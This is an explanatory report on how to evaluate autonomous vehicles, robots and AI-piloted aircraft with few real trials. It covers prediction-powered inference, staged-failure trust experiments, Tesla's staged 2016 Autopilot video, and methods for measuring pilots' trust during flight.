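The zero-failure formula does not account for anything the team knew before the first landing, so a developer with 10,000 simulated runs could fairly object to it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses the simulated runs as evidence and a small number of real runs to correct for errors in the simulation. Each real run must be paired with a simulated run of the same scenario.

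Suppose the aircraft succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated landings. The team also makes 50 paired landings, of which 45 succeed in simulation and 40 in reality. In the pairs, the simulator was too optimistic by 10 percentage points, so the team subtracts that from the large simulated sample:

corrected rate = 92% + (80% − 90%) = 82%

The precision of this estimate depends on the results of the individual pairs. A pair scores −1 if only the simulated landing succeeded, +1 if only the real one did, and 0 if both had the same result. The average score is −0.1 in both cases below, but the scores vary more in the second.

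| | All disagreements go one way | Disagreements split 7 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 40 | 38 |
| Only the simulated landing succeeded | 5 | 7 |
| Only the real landing succeeded | 0 | 2 |
| Both failed | 5 | 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 5/50 − 0.1² = 0.09 | 9/50 − 0.1² = 0.17 |
| Standard error from the pairs | 4.2 points | 5.8 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, found here by dividing the variance by 50 and taking the square root. The 10,000 simulated landings add almost nothing to this error. The 50 real landings alone would give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 5.7 points. If all the disagreements go one way, the 50 pairs are about as precise as 89 real landings on their own. If they split 7 to 2, the simulation adds nothing, even though the simulator's average error is the same in both cases. More simulated landings would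 not help in either case, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They combined 60 paired evaluations with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. To make the pairs agree better, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged the simulated result over slightly different starting positions.

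| Robot software | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| The same model, the three easier positions | About −0.05 | None |

Savings of a fifth to a quarter are useful, but small compared with the number of simulated runs they required. The last row is a concern for anyone testing a good system, because the robot did well from the three easier positions and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. Badithela and colleagues say that combining real and simulated runs helps only if the difference between the two results in each pair varies less than the real results do. A team can check this with its first few dozen pairs before starting a large simulation campaign.

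The method also assumes that the paired conditions are chosen at random from the same set as the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues had 3D models for about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library, after removing types that had no real counterpart. If the library's objects were easier to grip than the real ones, the correction would not remove the resulting bias. The equivalent mistake for an aircraft would be to pair only calm-weather landings and then use those pairs to correct simulated landings in every kind of weather. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) avoids this problem in principle by choosing at random which of its simulated trials to repeat on a real robot.

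Pairing helps least when failures are rare. Suppose all 21 paired landings succeed in both simulation and reality, and a million further simulated landings contain no failures. The scores don't vary, so the calculation above gives a standard error of zero. That can't be right, because the aircraft could still have a fault that the simulator leaves out. Only the paired landings can reveal such a fault, and 21 successes rule out only failure rates above 13%.

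Other methods try to learn more from each trial by choosing the test conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) allows 100 real trials and uses a statistical model to choose which camera angle, table height and object position to test. This can be efficient, but the trials are no longer a random sample, so the zero-failure formula doesn't apply.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates a car's accident rate from 118 selected 15-second tests, which total less than half an hour of driving. A random sample of 118 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5% per run, so any claim of a much lower accident rate depends on the weights the method gives the tests. Those weights may be reasonable, but they need separate evidence.

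### What a small demonstration can support

A few dozen runs are good at exposing a system that is much worse than its developer believes. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 21 independent runs depends on the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

*TeraSim* (2025) found gross errors when it tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, even though the simulator gave the software exact information about its surroundings. If a real car crashed that often, 720 miles of driving would have a 95% chance of including at least one crash, so testers would not need 275 million miles to discover the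 problem.

Small demonstrations can also show that a simulator is wrong. If a simulator predicts 99% success and the real aircraft fails twice in 21 landings, the prediction is doubtful, because an aircraft with a 99% success rate would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Twenty-one successful landings would be much weaker evidence for the simulator than the two failures are against it, since an aircraft with only a 95% success rate would often land successfully all 21 times.

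Measuring each landing gives more information than recording a pass or fail. Suppose the 21 landings are on average 2 metres left of the centreline, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The team then knows the average drift to within about half a metre. If the simulator predicted no drift, it needs correcting, even though every landing passed. Engineers can also use the measurements to estimate how often the aircraft would leave the runway, but they have to make assumptions about rare, large deviations they have not seen.

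Showing that the system is better than its crew takes more runs than the zero-failure table gives, because the crew's own success rate is uncertain too. Suppose the crew fails in 2 of 20 manual landings, and the aircraft then completes 29 without a failure. If the two were equally good, both failures would fall among the crew's landings about 16% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

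A fair crew briefing on the aircraft with 21 clean landings would include the wind, the lighting, the software version, and the fact that the results rule out a failure rate above about 13% in those conditions. A crew that fails in 10% of its own landings doesn't yet have good statistical grounds for handing landings over to the aircraft.

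## Choosing scenarios that show limits as well as successes

A crew that watches 20 landings learns mainly about the conditions that somebody picked for those 20. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft lands successfully 98% of the time in light winds but only 50% of the time in strong crosswinds, which it will meet on one landing in ten. Its overall success rate in service will be about 93%. A planner could fill the 20 landings in several ways:

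| How the planner fills 20 landings | Expected successes | What the crew can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Light winds only | 19.6 | Nothing about crosswinds |
| Conditions drawn at random from those in service | 18.6 | Roughly the right overall rate, but with a 36% chance of seeing no crosswind failure |
| Ten in light winds, ten in strong crosswinds | 14.8 | Where the aircraft fails, but with a total that is too low for service |

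Choosing scenarios at random helps a programme estimate how often the aircraft will succeed, while choosing them deliberately helps it find out when the aircraft will fail. A programme can do both if it reports each condition separately and weights the results by how common the conditions are. For example, if 90% of landings are in light winds, where the aircraft succeeds 98% of the time, and 10% are in crosswinds, where it succeeds 50% of the time, its overall success rate is 93%. The crew needs the separate rates more than the total. If they succeed 90% of the time by hand in light winds and 80% in crosswinds, they should leave light-wind landings to the aircraft and fly crosswind landings themselves. If they relied on the overall rate, they would wrongly hand over both.

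Planners also have to decide whether to warn the crew that a failure is coming, when in the session it should happen, and when to explain it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments in which researchers staged a failure and tracked how people's trust changed.

### A staged failure in a driverless pod

Jaguar Land Rover ran five small trials between 2016 and 2018 with a pod that travelled at about 6 miles per hour. People rode in it alone, with an emergency stop button and a radio, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each ride (Proctor, 2023, *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*).

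| Trial | People | Rides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 of about 4 minutes | Trust rose steadily |
| 2 | 6 | 24 over three days | Trust was still rising on the third day, though more slowly |
| 3 | 25 | 9, with a failure on the fifth | Trust fell sharply, then recovered at once |
| 4 | 25 | 9, with a failure on the first | Trust fell by about as much and recovered slowly |
| 5 | 40 | 4 of 8 minutes or 8 of 4 minutes | Trust was higher with the shorter rides |

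In the failure scenario, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and lost all power five seconds later. The wall was a fabric sheet with another 40 to 50 centimetres of space behind it. Riders learned only at the debriefing that engineers had programmed the stop.

Riders who experienced the failure on their fifth ride trusted the pod more after their seventh ride than they had just before the failure. Those who experienced it on their first ride needed six or seven more rides to regain their initial trust. After nine rides, the two groups gave the same ratings. An early failure therefore matters most when the session is short. If the riders in trial 4 had gone home after three rides, they would have left with much less trust than those in trial 3, although the pod was the same.

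Proctor suggests that several good rides had shown people what the pod could do, so they took the failure for a momentary glitch and their trust became appropriately calibrated. The claim about calibration is doubtful, because trust had gone up while the evidence for the pod had become slightly worse. A common way to estimate a success rate from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5 out of 6 (83%) after four good rides and 7 out of 9 (78%) after seven rides with one failure. Some riders may have counted a stop just short of the wall as a success, which would make their ratings more reasonable.

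The trials also gave riders little basis for calibrating their trust. The pod could drive itself, but here it followed waypoints that engineers had set in advance, so that everyone would get the same ride and the same failure. Riders therefore learned nothing about how the pod's own sensing and planning would handle a real wall.

Trial 5 should also worry planners. Both groups spent 32 minutes in the pod, but splitting the time into shorter rides apparently raised trust without giving people much more information about the vehicle. Proctor reports no statistical tests and warns against generalising from such small samples, so the sizes of all these effects are uncertain.

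### Following a robot that had just gone wrong

Riders said they trusted the pod less right after it failed. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, watching a robot make mistakes did not seem to change how people behaved afterwards.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

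*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The team also tested more serious failures with a few more people. In some runs, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and in others the robot pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most of these people still did not leave by the way they had entered. R&D World (2016) quotes Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot's directions, 2 waited beside it, and 3 used the marked exit.

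Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform poorly. If all 13 followed it, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for a run of clean landings. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect like the one found in a virtual version. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that 75% of remote participants followed a simulated robot that led them towards an exit, but only 60% did so if it had made a mistake beforehand. The physical experiment shows that the mistakes didn't put off most people, but it can't show that they had no effect.

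It is harder to say why people followed the robot. Georgia Tech's researchers think it may have become an authority figure under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers were concerned that people still seemed to believe in the robot's stated purpose. In Lee and See's terms, the sign on its side may have influenced people more than its performance did. But the volunteers also knew they were in an experiment, and Wagner admits that this makes it difficult to create a convincing emergency. Some may have guessed that the smoke was harmless and done what they thought the researchers wanted. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that about 95% of participants followed the robot's guidance in a later experiment with a surprise smoke alarm. That makes the earlier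 result less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show why people followed.

Planners should demonstrate failures in the task that the crew will have to either hand over to the system or keep. People raised doubts about the Georgia Tech robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Similarly, a crew that sees an aircraft taxi badly may not connect this with how it lands.

### One faulty drone among four

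When operators supervise several machines, a failure by one can lower their trust in all of them. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, cite a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which errors by unreliable aids lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Much of this research used students, so a US Air Force team repeated the test with experienced fighter pilots.

Each pilot sat in a cockpit simulator and supervised four drones through six scenarios. In four scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, they chose one drone to attack an important ground target.

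*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that a drone lagging in formation increased pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three drones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference to trust. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, cautions that it had only 13 pilots and needs repeating. Lagging is also a mild fault, and a more serious one, such as firing at the wrong vehicle, might well affect trust in the whole group.

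Mator and Piper describe separate trust in each machine as the ideal. That is right if the drone lagged because of a damaged motor. But if all four drones run the same software and the software caused the lag, the error is evidence about all of them, and a pilot who still trusts the other three as much as before is making a mistake. People who run demonstrations with several machines should therefore explain the cause of any failure, or say that it is not yet known.

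### Which failures people count

The failures that lower trust most are not necessarily the most dangerous. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after each video, people bet $2 of their payment on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The bet and the rating were combined into a score from −5 (sure the coin was the better bet) to 5 (sure the robot was).

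| What the first video showed | Average change in score | Average change if the same video went on to show a success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Robot freezes | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Robot puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Robot puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Robot puts a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

The differences between the five failures were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so their exact order is uncertain. But 42% of the people who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. Violette and colleagues suggest that people gave the robot credit for moving smoothly, even with the wrong object. The equivalent for a drone would be a smooth delivery to the wrong house. Planners should tell the crew when a run has failed, because people may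 not notice a failure if the system moves smoothly.

In the right-hand column, scores rose by 1.31 after a video of the robot succeeding. Scores after a video in which it failed and then succeeded were not statistically distinguishable from these, though with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a one-point difference. Still, someone editing a recording can include a failure followed by a success and leave viewers about as confident as if the failure had been cut.

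### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California streets. It opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself".

In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath about how his team had made a video promoting the company's self-driving technology. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, the car used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car crashed into a fence in the company's car park when the team tried to show the car parking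 with nobody inside. The video suggested that the system could stop at a red light and accelerate at a green one, but the report states that it could not.

Elluswamy testified that Tesla intended to show "what was possible to build into the system", rather than to portray accurately what customers could use in 2016. Tesla and Musk did not respond to Reuters. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and says on its website that the features do not make its cars autonomous.

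A demonstration can legitimately use one successful drive to show what might be possible, but viewers of Tesla's Autopilot video could not have known that this was its purpose. The Drive's *Elon Musk personally oversaw staged Tesla Autopilot video* notes that Musk reportedly told staff the message would be about what the car would be able to do, but the opening text described Autopilot in the present tense.

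Viewers also learn very little about reliability from the drive unless they know how many attempts the team made. A system that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 95% of the time is almost certain to have one. A perfect film therefore hardly helps viewers tell the two systems apart if the team can film ten attempts and publish the best. The better system is about three times as likely to succeed when the team has to announce a single attempt in advance.

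Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while on Autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash. Fortune (2023) reports that he may have been playing a game on his phone. Elluswamy's testimony does not establish that the video influenced Huang.

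### Will failures put operators off?

A developer might reply that showing failures is risky, because crews who see a good system fail may refuse to use it. The soldiers who never used the SWORD robot in Iraq show that distrust can last. In the virtual evacuation, the robot lost a fifth of its followers because of one earlier mistake.

In most of the experiments, though, trust recovered quickly. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence after two further successes. People whose first video showed only a failure still scored lower on average (3.88) than everyone else (4.58). In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), people built block structures with a robot in the same room. Their trust fell after the robot made a mistake, and returned to its initial level after the robot apologised,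 explained the mistake and promised to do better. The robot did this for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether the apology helped or whether people forgave a single error without needing one.

These experiments suggest that a single failure is unlikely to ruin an otherwise good demonstration. But they are weak evidence about a crew that has watched an aircraft crash, because they involved little danger and none of the participants would have to answer for a lost aircraft. If two successes restore nearly all the trust lost after a failure, a crew may also forget the limit that the failure was meant to show.

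Some loss of trust may also be appropriate, as when the crew in the landing example decides to fly crosswind landings by hand. If the crew also stops using the aircraft in light winds, the planner should show more landings in those conditions and explain why the failures don't apply there. Hiding the crosswind failures would lead the crew to trust the aircraft too much in crosswinds, which is more dangerous than trusting it too little in light winds.

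Explaining a system's limits before it fails seems to help preserve trust. Proctor cites several studies in which people who knew the limits lost little trust when the system made errors, presumably because they expected them. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested apologies, promises and extra reasons for trust after a robot's mistake, with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. Each could repair trust if the robot gave it when asking people to follow it again, but not straight after the mistake. A crew should therefore hear about a failure again just before the next decision it affects. An apology or a promise gives them no information about the machine, so the explanation should cover what caused the failure, the conditions in which it could happen again, and whether engineers have fixed it.

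### Faked autonomy

Several of these experiments relied on hiding facts from participants. A hidden researcher steered the evacuation robot, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. Participants in Violette and colleagues' experiment did not know that a person was controlling the robot arm. Jaguar Land Rover told riders that its pod would operate autonomously, but it was following preset waypoints towards a wall that engineers had put there.

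Staging a failure lets researchers show every participant the same failure at the same moment, which they can't count on with a real one, and keep it safe. But participants consent without knowing what they are agreeing to, and some may be frightened. Wagner warns that people who panic in a sham emergency could put themselves at risk. The University of Oxford asks researchers who plan to deceive participants to explain why no other method would work and how they will reduce harm and distress. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* covers informed consent and requires a sufficient debriefing.

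Those safeguards may be enough for a study of how trust works in general, because participants will probably never depend on the machine. But operators will use what they learn from a demonstration. If a person secretly steered the aircraft through a difficult landing, the crew's opinion of the aircraft is based on that person's skill. A debriefing could correct this, but only if it comes before the crew makes any real decisions, and even then some of the impression may persist.

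Planners can usually demonstrate failures without faking them. They can cover a sensor or cut a radio link so that the real system has to respond, or show recordings of real failures. If surprise matters, they can tell the crew that some runs will contain planted faults without saying which runs. This lets the crew consent to being surprised, though people who expect faults will probably watch more closely than they would in normal operation.

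### Putting a set together

For the aircraft in the landing example, a set of 20 runs with a safety pilot on board might look like this:

| Runs | How to choose them | What the crew knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Routine conditions | These show normal behaviour |
| 8 | Drawn by lot from the conditions expected in service | How the draw works |
| 6 | Three just below the crosswind limit and three above it | The limit and the reason for it |
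| 3 | A planted fault that the crew may have to handle | Faults will occur, but not when |

The routine runs come first because the pod trials suggest that an early failure can dominate a short session. After that, planners should vary the order between crews and avoid saving the successes for the end. Violette and colleagues point out that people give extra weight to what they saw most recently.

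Three demonstration landings above the crosswind limit may all succeed, and the crew could then conclude that the limit is too cautious. At a success rate of 50%, the chance of three successes is one in eight. The planner should have recordings of earlier crosswind failures ready and show them regardless of how the landings go.

There is still no evidence that such a mix works better than routine runs alone. In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, Miller (2022) proposes an experiment that could test this with drivers. One group would train only on routine situations, while another would also encounter ice, near-collisions, false alarms and hazards that the system misses. Both groups would return about a month later to face familiar and new situations. A programme with enough operators could run the same comparison with its own crews.

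### A disclosure checklist

Developers should answer these questions in writing for every demonstration, live or recorded, and give the answers to operators before they watch. The last column shows how the answers would have changed the impression Tesla's video gave.

| Question | What to disclose | Tesla's 2016 video |
|---|---|---|
| What did the team select? | The route, weather, tasks and software version, who chose them, and which expected conditions they left out | A predetermined route between two known points |
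| What did the team rehearse? | Practice runs in the same place, advance mapping, and any changes made to the software for the event | Test runs and 3D mapping |
| How many attempts did the team discard? | Every attempt since the series began, including crashes and aborted runs, with the reason for each | At least one crash during filming of the parking scene; the total is missing from the Reuters report |
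| Where did people help? | Takeovers, remote control, preset waypoints, and corrections by a protective system | Drivers took control in test runs, while the opening text described the person in the seat as doing nothing |

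## Measuring trust while the system is running

After a demonstration, a crew's trust in the aircraft can change several times in one flight. A pilot may relax for ten minutes, tense up as another aircraft closes in, and relax again before anyone hands out a questionnaire. Researchers have tried to record these changes with repeated ratings, control logs, eye trackers and heart monitors. None of these methods measures trust directly, so a planner needs to know what else could have produced each reading.

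### Questionnaires and ratings

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them experienced military pilots, in an F-16 simulator. Each directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. After every mission, participants scored the system from 0 to 100 on 12 items, including how dependable and predictable it was. A questionnaire can cover several aspects of trust, but participants have to rate a whole mission at once, and the last few minutes may influence their scores too much.

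The answers also depend on how difficult an opponent the system faced. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) asked six test pilot students to rate how appropriately a software agent behaved in dogfights against easy, medium and hard opponents. The ratings varied with the opponent's difficulty. That may be reasonable, since an agent can fly worse against a better opponent. But a programme that shows one crew an easy fight and another a hard one shouldn't compare their questionnaires.

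Continuous ratings reduce reliance on memory. Scielzo and Lin's participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet at any time, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of scale with people who directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors. The system's suggested routes switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning, so the researchers knew when trust ought to change.

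Of the 31 people asked for repeated ratings in that experiment, one refused to update the rating, two didn't answer the prompts reliably, and the researchers excluded six more because their ratings varied too little. Excluding those six made sense because the statistical model needed both high and low ratings. But a planner should keep such people in the data, because someone who enters 5 throughout while the routes get worse may be the overtrusting operator the measurement is meant to find.

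A high trust rating can also hide a specific doubt. In *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*, the journalist Sue Halpern (2022) describes trials she watched for DARPA's ACE programme at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. A veteran pilot sat in a grounded L-29 jet that the laboratory had turned into a simulator, while software fought for him. About once a minute a researcher asked how much he trusted the software, and he almost always said his trust was high. Afterwards he complained that in one fight the software had circled endlessly with its opponent, which in real life would have left him out of fuel or exposed to a second enemy.

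Both answers may have been sincere. He could have trusted the software to keep him alive for the next minute without trusting it to win. Asking separately about safety and winning would have shown the difference.

### Takeovers

In the Iowa simulator trials, a pilot could stop a fight by "paddling off", which the researchers took as a sign of distrust. Some fights were set up to go well and others to put the pilot in danger. According to one researcher, most pilots let the software continue when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't.

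One young Air National Guard pilot took over from the AI even when his aircraft had a chance of a good attacking position. He told the researchers that he wanted to find his limits with the AI, including what would be too cautious and what would get him killed. A graduate student who had helped design the experiment replied that he had completely violated its construct. His takeovers were misleading as a measure of trust, but he was trying to learn when to rely on the software, which is sensible in a simulator.

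Professional habit can also cause takeovers. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that when he tested uncrewed combat aircraft, his instinct as a test pilot was to stop if the machine surprised him, although unexpected behaviour could be good in that system. A log would record the same takeover whether he thought the manoeuvre was bad or just hadn't seen it before.

The amount of trust a person needs before leaving a task to the machine can also change. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023, discusses changes in this threshold separately from changes in trust. A pilot may be equally confident in the software at 10,000 feet and at 200 feet but take over only at 200 feet, because there is less time to recover from an error.

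These problems affect miles per disengagement, the single figure that developers of self-driving cars use, according to an FAA (2022) briefing on trust. The figure could double because the software improved, or because a manager told safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

When a person reviews a system's suggestions, researchers can record how the person responds. Gibbs and colleagues distinguish accepting a suggestion without reading it (high trust), checking it first (moderately low trust) and rejecting it (very low trust). Whether the trust is deserved depends on the suggestion. Someone who accepts a route through a no-fly zone without reading it is overtrusting the system.

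### Gaze and the second task

An operator who supervises a machine usually has other work. In the Iowa simulator, software flew the pilot's jet while he played a simple game on a cockpit display, in which his eight aircraft had to shoot down eight enemies. An eye tracker recorded when and for how long he looked up to check on the software. The researchers considered more checking a possible sign of distrust.

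Gibbs and colleagues expected almost the opposite: people who trusted the drones would look longer at the important parts of the screen, while doubtful people would keep shifting their gaze. Both ideas are plausible because looking up in the Iowa cockpit meant leaving another job, while the drone operators' job was on the screen. A planner therefore can't reuse a rule such as "more than 30% of gaze means distrust" from a different cockpit.

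The way a machine takes over a task can also change how closely people watch it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators perform several simulated tasks at once, with automation taking over a task either with or without the aviator's consent. With consent, the aviators relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time monitoring it unnecessarily. Gaze recorded when automation takes over without consent could therefore make an operator look more distrustful than they would be under a design that required it.

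The percentage of time a pilot spends looking at the aircraft also doesn't show how long they look away between checks. A pilot who checks the aircraft for 1 second in every 5 and one who checks it for 6 seconds in every 30 both spend 20% of their time checking, but the first looks away for 4 seconds at a time and the second for 24. If a collision could develop in 10 seconds, the second pilot is taking a serious risk that the percentage doesn't show. Test teams should therefore record the longest gap between checks as well.

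A pilot who trusts the software can concentrate on the second task, so her score on that task is another indication of trust. However, the score also depends on skill, practice and the difficulty of the task, and a pilot can score well by ignoring an aircraft that is about to hit something. The team needs a baseline from the same pilot. Suppose she finds 8 of 8 targets on the ground, 7 when an instructor she trusts is flying, and 5 when the software flies the same manoeuvres. The drop from 8 to 7 probably comes from being in the air. The further drop to 5 might reflect her doubts about the software, but the team should repeat the tests in a different order to rule out fatigue.

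### Heart rate and other bodily signals

Thomas Schnell, who founded the Iowa laboratory, had spent years recording heart activity, sweating and blood oxygen in people who operated vehicles. He began by using sensors on the face and heart to measure how much people enjoyed driving a luxury car. This history is a good reason to interpret such readings cautiously, because a pilot's heart may race from enjoyment, effort or fear, and hard manoeuvres add physical strain.

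Workload has many causes in a dogfight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on display. A rise in workload whenever the opponent gets close doesn't by itself show that the pilot trusts the software less. Comparing the same manoeuvre with software and with a human in control would help separate the effect of the manoeuvre from the effect of lower trust.

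Gibbs and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which brain and skin signals identified people's trust correctly in 71% of responses. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people trusted the car. If they trusted it 70% of the time, guessing "trust" every time would be almost as accurate.

Their own gaze-based model has a different limit. It sorts each person's trust into "high" and "low" around that person's median rating, so a rating of 4 out of 5 may count as low for one operator. Such a model might detect that an operator has become less confident, but it can't show that they are too confident.

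The equipment can also fail. Scielzo and Lin used a wireless wristband and lost much of their data because the simulator had a metal shell. Only the optical pulse sensor gave usable results. A team that plans to use wireless sensors should test them inside the actual cockpit before inviting any crews.

### Live flights in Iowa

"Everyone's a hero in the sim," Schnell told Halpern. Schnell's laboratory therefore also measured pilots in flight, using L-29s with sensors in the cockpit.

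Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, asked whether anyone could measure trust objectively during a dogfight. Nine pilots took part in an experiment made up of nine live-flight scenarios. In each, the pilot managed a wider mission while monitoring an agent that was supposed to be controlling the aircraft in a fight. The team calculated three indicators as the flight went on:

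- whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much attention the pilot gave to checking on the autonomy
- the pilot's mental workload

Highland and colleagues compared the indicators with conventional trust questionnaires and report that the questionnaires supported them as possible measures of trust. The indicators are useful because they are available during the flight, when a questionnaire would distract the pilot, but that doesn't make them more accurate than questionnaires. This experiment used what pilots said to validate the indicators, whereas SoarTech, a company that DARPA hired to model pilots' trust, was using bodily data to verify what pilots said. Agreement between two imperfect measures is some evidence for both, but the same misunderstanding about what "trust" means could affect every questionnaire. Nine pilots and nine scenarios also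 give at most 81 observations, and those from the same pilot are not independent.

Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to work out whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. If a pilot never disengages the agent, seldom checks it and has a low workload, those readings suggest high trust. The same readings would be reassuring if the agent flew safely in 99% of fights but alarming if it flew safely in 80%.

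A human pilot probably moved the controls for the agent. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual* reports that in the laboratory's early trust flights, a safety pilot in the front seat flew the L-29, following the AI's decisions. To the pilot being measured, the AI seemed to be flying. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* gives the same account, and Lyons and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Highland's, describe their own live-flight agent as a human pilot directed by software.

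This arrangement let researchers expose pilots to real acceleration and a real opponent before the software was ready to fly. But the person in the front seat of the L-29 could smooth out a rough command or refuse a dangerous one, and knowing that could have kept both the pilots' heart rates and their checking down. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* quotes Highland as saying that the pilot of the finished system is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". DARPA held a simulator event on pilots' trust in January 2023 and planned follow-up flights that year in the X-62A, which software does control.

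*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested an attention-calibration system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Participants flew through live combat manoeuvres with agents whose control was only simulated, and worked on other tasks related to the fight with and without the system. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, task performance and trust increased and workload decreased.

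That combination is promising, but an operator who neglects the aircraft could produce the same results, because neglect leaves more time for other tasks, reduces effort and may go with high trust. To show that attention was better calibrated, a test also has to check whether pilots looked at the aircraft when they needed to, for example by planting faults. Edwards Air Force Base describes a related approach, in which 24 pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with an AI assistant and once without. Besides workload and decisions, the test measured how well pilots diagnosed confusing system failures, where each answer is either right or wrong.

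### Telling the pilot what the software is about to do

Pilots can calibrate their trust during a fight only if they have some idea of how it is going. SoarTech interviewed pilots about what they wanted to know, then designed three cues for a head-mounted display and tried them in virtual reality. Taylor, who works there, reports these early findings:

| Cue | What the pilot saw or heard | Where the information came from | Early finding |
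|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and the trend | The software that was flying | Pilots found it useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive |
| Chance of winning | For example, a 75% chance of a win in the next 30 seconds | A separate assessor, using earlier performance in similar situations | It was hard to compute and useful only if reliable |
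| Coming manoeuvre | The direction and strength of a turn some seconds ahead, with a voice warning above a set g-force | The software's predictions | It didn't fully work in the evaluation, but should help more in real flight |

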